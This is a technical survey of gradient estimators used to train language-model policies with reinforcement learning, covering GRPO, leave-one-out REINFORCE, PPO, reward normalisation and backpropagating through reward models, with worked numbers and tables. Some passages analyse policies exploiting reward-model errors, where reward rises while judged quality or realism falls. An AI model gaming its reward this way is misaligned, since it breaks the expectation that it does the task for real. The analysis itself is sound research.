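Even with the full gradient, a judge's reasoning affects its reward only through the verdict. *Judging the Justification* (2026) points out that two judges equally likely to reach the correct verdict get the same reward, even if one reasons poorly. It therefore adds comparisons of reasoning quality when all the verdicts are correct. *J1* (2025) adds a reward for judging the same pair of answers correctly in both orders, which a judge that always picks the first answer can never earn.

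When a judge scores a policy, any sampling inside the judge makes f random. *OSReward* (2026) found that rerunning the same judge on the same input changed 6–9% of its verdicts. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, avoid this by skipping the written reasoning and reading the probability of "correct" from a single forward pass. They average this probability over both orders of the options and calibrate it on 1,024 labelled responses. After 100 GRPO steps with this reward, a 1.7-billion-parameter policy improved from 72.2% to 76.8% on a mathematics test. Training on the answer key reached 76.9%, while random rewards added only 0.65 points. The judge still made errors without sampling, and on problems that the policy mostly failed, the judge's average probability was 0.28 although only 17% of the answers were correct.

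## How noisy and how biased are the gradients used to train language-model policies?

A language-model policy makes hundreds or thousands of discrete choices in one response and usually gets a single reward at the end. The standard training methods all use score-function estimators and differ mainly in the number that multiplies the score. That number determines how noisy the gradient is and whether it is biased.

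### A response as a chain of token choices

The log-probability of a response y is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens y(1) to y(T). One rollout with reward r(y) and baseline b therefore gives the gradient estimate

(r(y) − b) × sum over t of ∇log π(y(t) | x, earlier tokens)

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's parameters. In code, the training program runs the finished response through the network, reads off the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens, multiplies their sum by the constant r(y) − b, and backpropagates. The tokens stay fixed in this backward pass. The program does not differentiate through the sampling of the third token or through its effect on the fourth.

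The score-function estimate is still unbiased, because the average over responses includes those with different tokens, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a policy writes two tokens, each of which is A with probability p, set by one shared logit. The reward is 1 for AA and 0 otherwise, so the average reward is p², and its slope with respect to the logit is 2p²(1 − p). The estimate is nonzero only for AA, which has probability p² and a score of 1 − p for each A. Its average is therefore p² × 2(1 − p), which equals the slope.

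Researchers often leave out the KL penalty when training on tasks with checkable answers, because some studies found that omitting it speeds up convergence and improves results. The outcome is then just the reward, which is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

### The leave-one-out baseline and GRPO

RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) applies the leave-one-out baseline to G responses to the same prompt. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) credits Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) with proposing it for language models.

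Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and used to train its R1 reasoning model, makes two changes. It subtracts the mean r̄ of the whole group, including the response itself, and it divides by the group's standard deviation σ:

advantage of response i = (r(i) − r̄)/σ

The first change only rescales the leave-one-out version:

r(i) − r̄ = (G − 1)/G × [r(i) − mean of the other G − 1 rewards]

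The estimate is therefore too short on average, by 25% with four responses and by about 6% with sixteen. This is a bias by the usual definition, but it shrinks every prompt's gradient by the same factor, so a larger learning rate makes up for it.

A group of four responses with rewards (1, 0, 0, 0) has a mean reward of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433.

| Response | Reward | Leave-one-out | Minus group mean | Divided by standard deviation |
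|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

If two of the four responses are correct, GRPO's advantages are +1 for the correct responses and −1 for the wrong ones. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the policy gradient.

### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

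Consider a single prompt with 0/1 rewards, and let p be the probability that the policy answers it correctly. The average score over correct responses is ∇p/p, and the average over wrong responses is −∇p/(1 − p). All the methods so far weight a response using only the rewards in its group, so the average update for the prompt is always some number times ∇p. Each method therefore gets the direction for a single prompt right and can only get its size wrong. (This assumes that the loss adds up the tokens of a response. Code that averages over tokens instead also gives responses of different lengths different weights.)

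For leave-one-out the multiplier is 1, and for the group mean it is (G − 1)/G. For GRPO it depends on p:

multiplier = average of √(q(1 − q)) / [p(1 − p)]

where q is the fraction of correct responses in the group. As the group grows, q approaches p and the multiplier approaches 1/√(p(1 − p)). This agrees with a general result that Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Group Policy Gradient*, proved for any reward: GRPO's estimate converges to the exact gradient divided by the standard deviation of the reward.

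| Success rate of the prompt | G = 4 | G = 16 | Very large group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.62 | 1.93 | 2.00 |
| 10% | 1.69 | 2.85 | 3.33 |
| 1% | 1.73 | 3.73 | 10.05 |

With four responses, the division hardly changes the relative weight of prompts. With sixteen, a prompt that the policy solves 1% of the time counts almost twice as much as one it solves half the time. By symmetry, so does a prompt it solves 99% of the time.

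The GRPO gradient can have the wrong direction when a batch combines several prompts. Suppose a small change in the parameters would raise the success rate of a 50% prompt by 1 point and lower that of a 10% prompt by 0.8 points. The average reward would rise, but with the weights for G = 16 the change scores 1.93 × 1 − 2.85 × 0.8 = −0.35, so GRPO updates the parameters against it. In the limit of large groups, GRPO maximises the sum of 2 arcsin(√p) over the prompts instead of the sum of p, where p is a prompt's success rate.

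### Biased advantages do not always bias the gradient

In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined groups with mixed rewards, the only groups that contribute an update. If the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability p = 0.1, about 66% of groups of four are all wrong. The remaining groups have at least one correct response, so their mean reward is at least 0.25 and averages 0.29. Their advantages are therefore too low by 0.19 on average. The error is zero at p = 0.5, and for easier prompts the advantages are too high. The error shrinks as the group grows, falling to 0.08 for the p = 0.1 prompt with eight responses.

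Yang and colleagues state that the error disappears when the all-wrong and all-correct groups are included. The same example shows why. A wrong response has a true advantage of −0.1. Its estimated advantage averages −0.28 in mixed groups and is zero in all-wrong groups, so the overall average is −0.075. A correct response has a true advantage of 0.9 and an average estimate of 0.675. Both averages are three quarters of the true value, the factor (G − 1)/G again.

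Their proposed correction, HA-DW, keeps a running estimate C of the policy's overall accuracy. If a group's success rate is below C, the method multiplies the advantages of correct responses by exp(M) and those of wrong responses by exp(−M), where M is the distance between the two rates. If the group's rate is above C, it does the reverse. With C = 0.5 and one correct response in four, 0.75 becomes 0.96 and −0.25 becomes −0.19. (A constant factor, which the example sets to 1, multiplies everything.)

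HA-DW raised average accuracy by 0.9 to 2.9 points on five mathematics benchmarks and by 1.6 to 3.4 points on two coding benchmarks when added to GRPO and two of its variants on three models. With 0/1 rewards, however, the method can only change how much each prompt counts, as explained above, and it mostly gives extra weight to prompts that are much harder or much easier than average. The gains are therefore better evidence that reweighting prompts helps than that the gradient's direction is biased. An ablation fits this reading, since replacing the running estimate with a fixed threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 kept 1.3 to 1.6 of the 2.2 points gained on mathematics with the smaller Qwen model.

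In tasks with several turns, too, a biased advantage need not bias the gradient. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that if a reward arrives at every turn, GRPO's advantage at turn h is off by the rewards already received plus the change in expected reward since the start. They call this a bias that grows with each turn. But both quantities are fixed before the policy acts at turn h, so, like a baseline, they add noise to the gradient without changing its average.

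With graded rewards, GRPO can reinforce a wrong response. If a group's rewards are (−1, −2, −2, −2) and all four responses are wrong, the first still gets an advantage of +0.75 because it is the least bad. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, prevent this by never letting the baseline fall below the lowest reward that counts as correct. With that threshold at 0, all four advantages become negative. They trained models to grade pairs of answers and found that this version generalised better than GRPO between coding and mathematics, in both directions. However, the exact gradient of such a reward also favours the least bad response, so the problem comes from the grading scale rather than GRPO's estimate. The clipped baseline deliberately departs from that gradient.

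### When does normalisation help?

Ge and colleagues argue that dividing by the standard deviation acts as an adaptive step size. Larger gradient steps are safe where the curvature is small, because the gradient changes slowly there. For a prompt with exactly one correct answer and a policy whose logits are linear in the parameters, they prove that the curvature is at most a constant times p(1 − p). The curvature is therefore small for prompts that the policy nearly always or nearly never solves, and dividing by √(p(1 − p)) gives these prompts larger steps.

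The guaranteed speed-up depends on the average standard deviation of the rewards across prompts and training steps. Normalised updates have a better convergence bound than unnormalised ones if

2.5 × (average standard deviation) < 1

that is, if the average is below 0.4. A prompt at 50% has a standard deviation of 0.5, so some prompts must be clearly easier or harder than that. In one of their training runs, the left side of the condition fell to 0.47.

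The proof also assumes that different prompts involve unrelated directions in parameter space. If so, improving the policy on one prompt never harms it on another, and the conflict in the example above cannot arise. The weights then affect how fast the policy improves on each prompt but not where training ends up. Ge and colleagues measured the angles between the gradients of different prompts and found them nearly perpendicular at the start of training but increasingly aligned or opposed later.

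The second method, IS-GRPO, does not need this assumption. It samples each prompt with probability proportional to its standard deviation, then applies the normalised update. The two factors cancel, so the average update points along the exact gradient, while each step keeps its adaptive size.

In the experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on grade-school mathematics with eight responses per prompt. After 300 steps, the normalised version led the unnormalised one in training accuracy by about 3 points on easy problems and about 7 on hard ones. A 7-billion-parameter model showed a similar ordering on harder problems. On a training set it could already mostly solve, normalisation made no measurable difference, but IS-GRPO kept a small lead over the unnormalised version. The theory assumes exact standard deviations, but eight responses give only a rough estimate. With eight responses,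 the multiplier formula gives the hardest prompts only about 1.4 times the weight of a prompt the model solves half the time.

The main argument against normalisation is that it enlarges very small differences in reward. A group with rewards (0.701, 0.700, 0.700, 0.700) gets exactly the same advantages as one with rewards (1, 0, 0, 0), namely 1.73 for the first response and −0.58 for each of the others. If the difference of 0.001 is due to chance, the update is pure noise, but as large as the update for (1, 0, 0, 0). Rewards of 0 or 1 avoid this problem in groups of at most sixteen responses, because any group containing both rewards has a standard deviation of at least 0.24.

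Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, observed the problem on Pendulum, a simulated balancing task with a continuous reward. With episodes of 25 steps, group standard deviations near the top of the range were 22 times those near the bottom early in training, and 657 times later on. The normalised version performed worse than the unnormalised one, Dr. GRPO. In their other control settings, the two versions scored within 0.003 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1.

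| Setting | Effect of dividing by the standard deviation | Condition that explains it |
|---|---|---|
| 0/1 rewards, prompts of mixed difficulty (Ge and colleagues, 1.5B) | 3 to 7 points better midway through training | Prompts differ in curvature and interfere little |
| 0/1 rewards, mostly solved prompts (Ge and colleagues, 7B) | No clear difference | Few prompts are still active, and they are similar |
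| Continuous reward, Pendulum with 25 steps (Wei and colleagues) | Worse | Some groups have almost no real differences in reward |
| Continuous reward, other control settings (Wei and colleagues) | Almost none | Groups vary by similar amounts, or the task is easy |

Low reward variance also causes problems without normalisation. In *RAGEN-2* (2026), Wang, Gui and colleagues trained agents on puzzles, navigation and mathematics with an objective that included a KL penalty and a bonus for varied outputs. They proved that the size of a prompt's reward gradient is at most a constant times the standard deviation of its rewards. The gradient of the other two terms was about the same for all prompts, so on prompts with nearly equal rewards the update came mostly from these terms, which are unrelated to the task. The agents' reasoning drifted towards templates that varied from sample to sample but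 hardly depended on the input.

To test this explanation, Wang and colleagues sorted the prompts of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, by reward variance and trained on one quarter at a time. Success was 21.1% with the highest-variance quarter, 19.5% with the next, and 10.7% and 11.0% with the other two. Keeping only the prompts that account for 90% of the total variance raised success from 12.9% to 23.6%. Keeping all prompts but only the best and worst responses to each raised it to 16.8%. They attribute the smaller gain to amplified noise on prompts whose responses hardly differ.

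Filtering by variance works only if variance reflects the policy's choices. In FrozenLake, a navigation game, the benefit disappeared when 80% or more of the moves had random results. Filtering also lowered performance by 5 points in a GRPO run where all prompts had similar variance, so the filter discarded useful data.

### The same credit for every token

GRPO and leave-one-out REINFORCE give every token in a response the same advantage, so a decisive step in a proof gets the same weight as the filler words around it. This does not bias the gradient, but it adds noise that grows with the length of the response.

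Mishra and colleagues examined the gradients while training a 4-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics. For groups of two, four and eight responses, they stacked the responses' gradient contributions into a matrix and computed its effective rank, roughly the number of directions that account for most of its magnitude. The effective rank was about 2 for every group size. They conclude that extra responses add precision but no new directions, although the model still learned faster with larger groups.

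A group of two has an effective rank of at most 2, so the finding matters only for larger groups. In those groups, the advantages alone explain some of the drop. If one response in eight is correct, its advantage is 0.875 and the others get −0.125, so the effective rank would be 3.5, not 8, even if the eight scores were perpendicular and equally long. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the rest of the drop comes from similar wording among responses to the same prompt, but they did not test this. A batch with many prompts combines many such matrices, so its total gradient can cover far more directions.

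### PPO: a critic and a clipped ratio

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard method before GRPO, gives each token its own advantage. It trains a second network, the critic, to predict the final reward from the prompt and the tokens so far. Write V(t) for the critic's prediction before token t. With a single reward r at the end, two simple estimates of the advantage of token t are

r − V(t) and V(t+1) − V(t)

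The first estimate uses the actual outcome and treats the critic only as a baseline, so an error in V(t) adds noise but no bias. The second estimate replaces the outcome with the critic's next prediction, V(t+1), which is known as bootstrapping. This removes the noise from the rest of the response, but an error in V(t+1) biases the gradient. Suppose the expected reward is 0.5 before a token and 0.9 after it, but the critic predicts 0.7 for the second value. The estimated advantage is then 0.2 instead of 0.4 in every rollout, and a larger batch doesn't correct it.

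PPO blends the two with a parameter λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 it uses only the actual outcome, and at λ = 0 only the next prediction. In between, the outcome's weight falls by a factor of λ with each remaining token. With λ = 0.95 and 1,000 tokens, the first token's advantage practically ignores the actual reward. Wei and colleagues therefore tie λ to the length H of the response:

λ = 1 − 1/(αH)

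The weight of the actual outcome at the first token is then about exp(−1/α), regardless of length. This weight is 0.00005 for α = 0.1, 0.14 for α = 0.5 and 0.51 for α = 1.5.

The clipped ratio is a second source of bias. To get several updates from the same rollouts, PPO multiplies each token's advantage A by the ratio ρ of its current probability to its probability when the policy sampled it. It then maximises

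min(ρ × A, clip(ρ) × A)

where clip(ρ) keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a token with A = 1 whose ratio has reached 1.3 contributes the constant 1.2, so its gradient is zero. With A = −1 and the same ratio it contributes −1.3, and the gradient still pushes its probability down. At the first update after sampling, every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. Later the updates omit some tokens, so their average is no longer the gradient of the expected reward. This bias is deliberate, because it keeps the policy from moving far on old data. The original version of GRPO uses the same clipping.

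### PPO and GRPO across batch sizes

On simulated control tasks, Chen and colleagues compared PPO with a group baseline, which uses the mean return at each time step in place of a critic. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, PPO scored 1,346 and the group baseline 1,032 with four parallel rollouts. With 128 rollouts, PPO scored 1,517 and the group baseline 2,774. The ranking reversed in the same way on a lunar-landing task.

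Wei and colleagues explain such reversals by separating bias and variance in the direction of the gradient. They leave out its length because common optimisers such as AdamW largely ignore it. Two numbers describe an estimator. The alignment c is the cosine of the angle between its average and the exact gradient, so c = 1 means no directional bias. The noise scale ν is its variance, per rollout, divided by the squared length of its average. For a batch of B rollouts, the expected cosine between the estimate and the exact gradient is approximately

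c / √(1 + ν/B)

Larger batches reduce ν/B but cannot raise the cosine above c. On this measure, GRPO's factor (G − 1)/G costs nothing, while errors from a critic can lower c. If GRPO has the better alignment and PPO the lower noise, the two can cross at

B* = (c_P² × ν_G − c_G² × ν_P) / (c_G² − c_P²)

where P stands for PPO and G for GRPO. For example, let PPO have c = 0.8 and ν = 500, and GRPO c = 1 and ν = 2,000. At a batch size of 128 the cosines are 0.36 for PPO and 0.25 for GRPO. At 8,192 they are 0.78 and 0.90. The crossover is at about 2,170.

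Wei and colleagues checked the formula by computing a near-exact gradient from about two million rollouts at several points in the training of small control policies. The predicted cosines had a median error of 0.003 on HalfCheetah and 0.015 on Pendulum. On HalfCheetah, every version of PPO had lower alignment than GRPO, but PPO had lower noise in 66 of 90 comparisons. GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 for episodes of 5 steps to 4,032 for episodes of 200 steps, so at that length a batch of 4,000 rollouts would give a cosine of only about 0.7. For the untrained policy on the shortest Pendulum task, using the group mean as a baseline reduced the noise scale from about 70,000 to 10.

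They then trained two language models with matched batch sizes. A 3-billion-parameter model solved mathematics problems in one response, and a 4-billion-parameter agent worked in a computer terminal for up to 64 turns. Both methods used the same policy objective, which drops tokens whose ratio falls outside a wide range instead of clipping the ratio. The table gives average test scores in percent. A lower α means the method relies more on the critic.

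| Task | Batch size | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal agent | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal agent | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
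| Terminal agent | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

PPO led with small batches, and GRPO caught up as the batches grew. GRPO clearly overtook only the PPO version that relied most on the critic, which is the most biased. The other two PPO versions tied with GRPO at the largest batches. In the control tasks, GRPO needed larger batches to overtake PPO when episodes were longer. On Pendulum, it overtook the most critic-dependent version at a batch size of 4 for 5-step episodes, 256 for 25-step episodes and 65,536 for 200-step episodes.

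The evidence linking these scores to the cosine formula is weaker for language models, because Wei and colleagues measured alignment and noise scale only on the control tasks. The language-model runs also used AdamW, averaged over tokens and sometimes trained on slightly outdated rollouts. They used only the normalised form of GRPO, so they do not show whether normalisation helps. The terminal results come from one training run per setting, and the mathematics results are averages of three.

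A more accurate critic did not clearly help either. In the mathematics runs, a critic given the reference solution as well as the policy's input explained 97% of the variance in reward at the last token, compared with 53% for a critic given only the policy's input. The policies trained with the two critics differed by at most 0.3 points on average across the test benchmarks.

Training the critic also takes computation. In the terminal task, PPO with a batch of 128 used 91 GPU-hours and scored about as well as GRPO with a batch of 512, which used 342 GPU-hours. The 91 GPU-hours exclude about 50 for pretraining the critic, which several runs can share. At a batch size of 2,048, GRPO matched both versions of PPO with 18 to 29% less computation.

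## Can the policy's gradient be sent straight through the reward model?

GRPO and PPO use the reward only as a number, which is all a verifier can supply. A learned reward model is a neural network, so backpropagation can also compute its gradient, which is how the reward would change if the text changed slightly. Several recent methods pass this gradient back into the policy instead of using the score function.

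### What the slopes add

A reward model reads each token as an embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the network. One backward pass gives, for every position in the response, the slope G of the score with respect to the embedding at that position. Multiplying G by the embedding e(k) of any token k gives a slope for that token:

g(k) = G · e(k)

The straight-through estimate for the logits at that position is then p(j) × (g(j) − ḡ), as for any other discrete choice. Suppose the policy is writing a film review and its next word is "dull" with probability 0.6, "fine" with 0.3 and "superb" with 0.1. If the slopes g(j) are −1.0, 0.2 and 1.5, their probability-weighted average ḡ is −0.39 and the logit gradients are −0.37, 0.18 and 0.19. The policy becomes more likely to write "superb", even if it sampled "dull".

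Backpropagating through the reward model gives the reward's slope for every possible token at every position. For a response with 64 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that is about two million slopes, while a score-function estimate gets only one number per response, the reward. Each position also receives its own credit, whereas GRPO gives every position in a response the same credit.

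The slopes only predict how the score would differ between a review with "superb" and one with "dull". As with any straight-through estimate, the prediction is reliable only if the score changes almost linearly between the two embeddings. Each token also influences which tokens the policy generates next. Accounting for this effect requires backpropagating through the policy as it processes its own earlier tokens, so the relaxation can add bias at every position.

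### GRADE: reward gradients on film reviews

*GRADE* (Nel, 2026) sends the gradient straight through the reward model to train Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters. The policy reads the opening of a film review and should continue it in a positive tone for up to 64 tokens. The reward model is the same base network with frozen weights and a small classifier on top that Nel trained on 5,000 labelled reviews. Sharing the base network gives the two models the same vocabulary, which the method requires.

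Plain GRADE feeds Gumbel-softmax blends both to the policy's next step and to the reward model. GRADE-STE feeds real tokens forward and uses the blends only in the backward pass. To save memory, each blend covers only the 256 most likely tokens. Nel trained with each method for 250 steps, using 16 responses per step and a KL penalty with β = 0.1, then scored the policies on prompts from 25,000 held-out reviews.

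| Method | Test reward | Gradient "variance" | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRADE-STE | 0.763 | 0.003 | 2 hours |
| REINFORCE | 0.617 | 0.050 | 1 hour |
| Plain GRADE | 0.590 | 68.44 | 2 hours |
| PPO | 0.510 | not reported | 1.5 hours |

GRADE-STE clearly got the highest reward. With 25,000 test prompts, the standard error of each mean is only about 0.002, so the choice of prompts does not explain the gaps. A second training run might give different results, and Nel reports no repeated runs. Nel's significance tests compare rewards from the last fifth of the training steps, and steps within one run are not independent.

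The comparison also left out stronger competing methods. REINFORCE used a running average of past rewards as its baseline instead of the leave-one-out mean of several responses to the same prompt, and GRPO was not included. A small batch and a short run favour a low-noise estimator even if it is biased, as Wei and colleagues found when they compared PPO with GRPO.

The scorer is a bigger problem. The held-out prompts keep the policy from being tested on reviews it trained on, but the only scorer Nel names is the reward classifier that GRADE-STE trained the policy against for 250 steps. A policy that had learned to exploit the classifier's errors would also get a high test reward.

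The KL divergence from the reference model suggests that this may have happened, since it reached about 10 to 12 for GRADE-STE and stayed near zero for REINFORCE. A policy can reach a high reward without departing so far from the reference model. If half of the reference model's continuations were already positive, a policy that wrote only those would have a KL divergence of log 2 ≈ 0.69. If the plotted KL is the one in the training objective, the penalty for GRADE-STE was 1.0 to 1.2, at least as large as the maximum reward of 1. The penalised objective would then be about −0.3 for GRADE-STE and 0.6 for REINFORCE, so REINFORCE did better on the objective that both were supposed to maximise.

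Plain GRADE shows the problem with using blends in the forward pass. Its reward stayed around 0.35 during training, when the classifier was given blends, but its validation reward was 0.587. This suggests that the classifier scored blends quite differently from real text by the same policy. The blends were also very smooth because the temperature was still high. Nel planned to lower it from 2.0 to 0.5 over 2,000 steps, but it had only reached 1.82 after 250.

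### Did lower variance explain the gain?

Nel attributes the gain to low gradient variance and sketches a proof that, under mild conditions on the reward, the Gumbel-softmax gradient never has higher variance than the score-function gradient. The table contradicts this, since plain GRADE's variance is more than a thousand times that of REINFORCE. The claim is also false for the yes-or-no choice that illustrated the temperature trade-off. At temperature 0.1, the Gumbel-softmax estimate has a variance of 0.35, while the score-function estimate has a variance of 0.0625 without a baseline and zero with the average outcome as baseline. Nel's next proposition, that the Gumbel-softmax gradient's variance grows as the temperature falls, is correct and implies that no such bound can hold at every temperature.

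The comparison between GRADE-STE and REINFORCE is harder to interpret because the table labels its figures as variances and the text describes them as standard deviations. If they are standard deviations, the variances differ by a factor of about 280. If they are variances, the standard deviations differ by a factor of about 4.

Neither reading shows which gradient is more useful, because Nel does not compare the spread with the size of the gradient. Dividing a gradient by 16 divides its standard deviation by 16 but makes it no more accurate. A fair comparison would use something like Wei and colleagues' noise scale and also measure the bias, which is unknown for GRADE-STE.

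### What should the reward model read?

A reward model can take real tokens, blends of them, or something in between as input. Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment*, compared these inputs in discrete diffusion language models, which start from fully masked text and fill in a few tokens at each step. Before each step, their method adjusts the logits of the masked positions with a few updates along the reward model's gradient. This steers a single response without changing the language model's parameters.

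Each simple choice has its own error. If the reward model reads the average embedding under the current probabilities, backpropagation is exact for that input, but the input may lie far from any real token. If it reads a sampled token and uses the straight-through derivative, the input is real, but the gradient treats it as if it were the average. Both errors grow as the probabilities spread out. The proposed method, EntRGi, mixes the two inputs:

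input = (1 − w) × average embedding + w × sampled token's embedding

The weight w is the entropy of the position's probabilities divided by the maximum possible entropy, log K. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is zero when one token has probability 1 and reaches log K ≈ 11 when all K tokens are equally likely.

The formula favours real tokens where the model is uncertain, but when a position is split evenly between two tokens, its entropy is 0.69 and w is only about 0.06. The reward model then receives a blend of roughly 53% of one token and 47% of the other, which is about as far from real text as a blend of two tokens can be. At the entropies of 4 to 6 that are typical early in generation, w is between 0.36 and 0.55, so the input is still a mixture. Tejaswi and colleagues argue that their mixture is better than straight-through at every entropy, but they assume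 that the reward model's error is small near real tokens and grows steadily with distance from them.

The table gives results for Dream, a seven-billion-parameter model, on prompts from three benchmarks. For each benchmark, the reward is the average score that the reward model guiding the responses gave to the best of four. The judge is a separate 72-billion-parameter model.

| What the reward model reads | Reward-Bench-2: reward | judge | JudgeBench: reward | judge | RM-Bench: reward | judge |
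|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 2.99 | 4.15 | 1.65 | 3.91 | 5.11 | 4.02 |
| Average embedding | 3.95 | 4.22 | 2.30 | 3.97 | 5.45 | 4.02 |
| Sampled token, straight-through | 3.62 | 4.22 | 1.87 | 3.93 | 5.11 | 4.00 |
| Mixture (EntRGi) | 3.91 | 4.25 | 2.44 | 3.98 | 5.70 | 4.04 |

Gradient guidance with EntRGi raised the reward by 0.6 to 0.9 points but the judge's score by only 0.02 to 0.10, with reported errors of 0.01 to 0.03. The differences between the three inputs were even smaller. Guidance helped more at a sampling temperature of 0.1 than at 0.7; the lower temperature makes the four unguided responses more alike. At 0.1, guidance raised the judge's score on Reward-Bench-2 from 3.74 to 4.22.

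The average embedding did better than one might expect, given that such inputs never occur in real text. This may be partly because of how language models process blends. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, fed blended tokens to a 32-billion-parameter model and compared its predictions with those for each token alone. The prediction for a blend nearly matched that for the token with the most weight and was very different from that for the token with the second most. In 60/40 blends, the first two or three layers represented both tokens, but later layers gradually dropped the one with less weight.

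This is reassuring about the scores of blends but worrying about their slopes. If reward models, which are usually fine-tuned language models, behave in the same way, the score will be nearly flat around each real token and change mostly where two tokens are close to a tie. A slope at a real token would then be a poor guide to the effect of replacing that token. But GRADE-STE raised its reward using such slopes, so they must carry some information.

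### Does following the slopes make over-optimisation worse?

Sending the gradient through the reward model may lead the policy to exploit the reward model's errors more. With the score-function estimator, the policy can exploit an error only after it has sampled text that triggers the error. The reward model's gradient also pushes the policy towards tokens it has not sampled, in directions that the reward model's training data did not constrain. But a less noisy gradient would increase any reward faster, even a flawed one, so a method that over-optimises after fewer steps isn't necessarily worse at the same level of reward.

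Tejaswi and colleagues varied the number of slope updates per generation step and found the usual signs of over-optimisation. Both the reward and the judge's score generally improved up to three or four updates. With more than four, the judge's score collapsed, while the reward on Reward-Bench-2 kept rising up to about five updates. This shows that slopes can over-optimise a reward model, but the experiment did not compare them with a gradient-free method at the same reward.

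Zekri and Boullé (2025) come closer to a direct comparison in *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models with Policy Gradient Methods*. They fine-tuned a diffusion model that writes DNA sequences of 200 bases, to make its sequences activate genes more strongly in a human cell line. DRAKES, an earlier method, sends the reward model's gradient through Gumbel-softmax samples, while their method, SEPO, uses a score-function gradient with PPO-style clipping.

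A held-out model predicted the activity. The other columns measure whether the sequences remained realistic. Chromatin accessibility is the share of sequences that a separate classifier predicts to be accessible to the cell's machinery. The 3-mer correlation compares how often each run of three bases appears in generated and real sequences.

| Method | Predicted activity | Chromatin accessibility (%) | 3-mer correlation |
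|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.17 | 1.5 | −0.061 |
| DRAKES | 5.61 | 92.5 | 0.887 |
| DRAKES without KL penalty | 6.44 | 82.5 | 0.307 |
| SEPO | 7.55 | 99.5 | 0.500 |
| SEPO with extra sampling steps | 7.64 | 99.9 | 0.638 |

Removing the KL penalty from DRAKES raised predicted activity but lowered both measures of realism, a sign of over-optimisation. In this experiment, the score-function method, which does not use the reward model's gradient, reached higher predicted activity than either version of DRAKES. Its sequences were also more realistic on both measures than those of DRAKES without the penalty.

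The result is only suggestive, because SEPO and DRAKES differ in more than their gradient estimator. DRAKES with its penalty also kept by far the best 3-mer correlation. SEPO may also have lost variety. Its worst sequence out of 640 had a predicted activity of about 6, while the worst from the other methods were between 0 and 2. Zekri and Boullé take this as a sign of stability, but a model that had settled on a few successful patterns would produce the same result.

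In a second method, RGRL, Tejaswi and colleagues use slopes to guide the generation of responses, then train the model to make those responses more likely. The training step uses only real tokens and doesn't use the slopes to compute the policy's gradient, so it is less exposed to their bias. For the same number of training steps, RGRL achieved a reward up to 0.90 points, or 70%, higher than a version of GRPO for diffusion models. However, it was faster in running time in only one of four settings, because differentiating the reward model takes extra computation. The comparison again used the reward that the method had optimised as the score.

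### The value-gradient hypothesis

The methods so far deliberately send reward slopes into the policy. Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* that ordinary GRPO and PPO already do something similar. To explain why methods without a critic assign credit well over long responses, they propose that the backward pass through the policy carries an approximate value gradient, the slope of the expected future reward with respect to the network's internal state.

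The argument begins with a rollout in which everything is differentiable, including the actions. Backpropagating through it produces, at each step, a signal whose average is the value gradient. A lemma then connects this to GRPO by equating the score-function and pathwise gradients when an action is a mean plus noise. For example, if a = θ + w, with w standard normal, and the reward is a², the score-function estimator averages a² × w and the pathwise estimator averages 2a. Both averages equal 2θ.

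The lemma requires a continuous action with additive noise and a differentiable reward, and tokens meet neither condition. No small shift turns one token into another, so He and Wu's impossibility result applies. Asadulaev and colleagues therefore apply the lemma to a continuous relaxation of the rollout and treat the real rollout as an approximation to the relaxed one.

In the real rollout, the gradient flows from later positions to earlier ones through attention, the mechanism by which a transformer reads its earlier states, but not through the sampled token itself. The paper bounds the resulting error by a constant times √(H/log V), where H is the entropy of the policy at that token and V is the vocabulary size. The error is therefore small if the policy is nearly certain of most tokens.

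However, the piece is missing only by comparison with the relaxed rollout. The score-function gradient of the real policy is already exact on average. Let h be an internal state at position t. By the same derivation as for the logits,

slope of average reward with respect to h = average of [reward × sum over k ≥ t of ∂log π(y(k))/∂h]

The right-hand side is the signal the training program sends back to h. The equation holds no matter how uncertain the policy is, as in the earlier two-token example where only AA earned a reward.

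The hypothesis is partly right because the backward signal does average to the value gradient of the real policy. But this follows from the ordinary score-function identity, which doesn't require a relaxation, a differentiable reward or low entropy. Having the correct average also doesn't explain why long responses are manageable, because an unbiased signal can still be extremely noisy.

Another problem with the signal's definition is that Asadulaev and colleagues measure it at the transformer's final layer and describe it as flowing between positions there. By their own equation, each layer takes its input from the layer below, so the final state at one position does not feed any later position through attention. The argument would need to use an earlier layer.

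They also derive a prediction for when reinforcement learning will help most. The expected gain is proportional to the usable value-gradient signal times the headroom:

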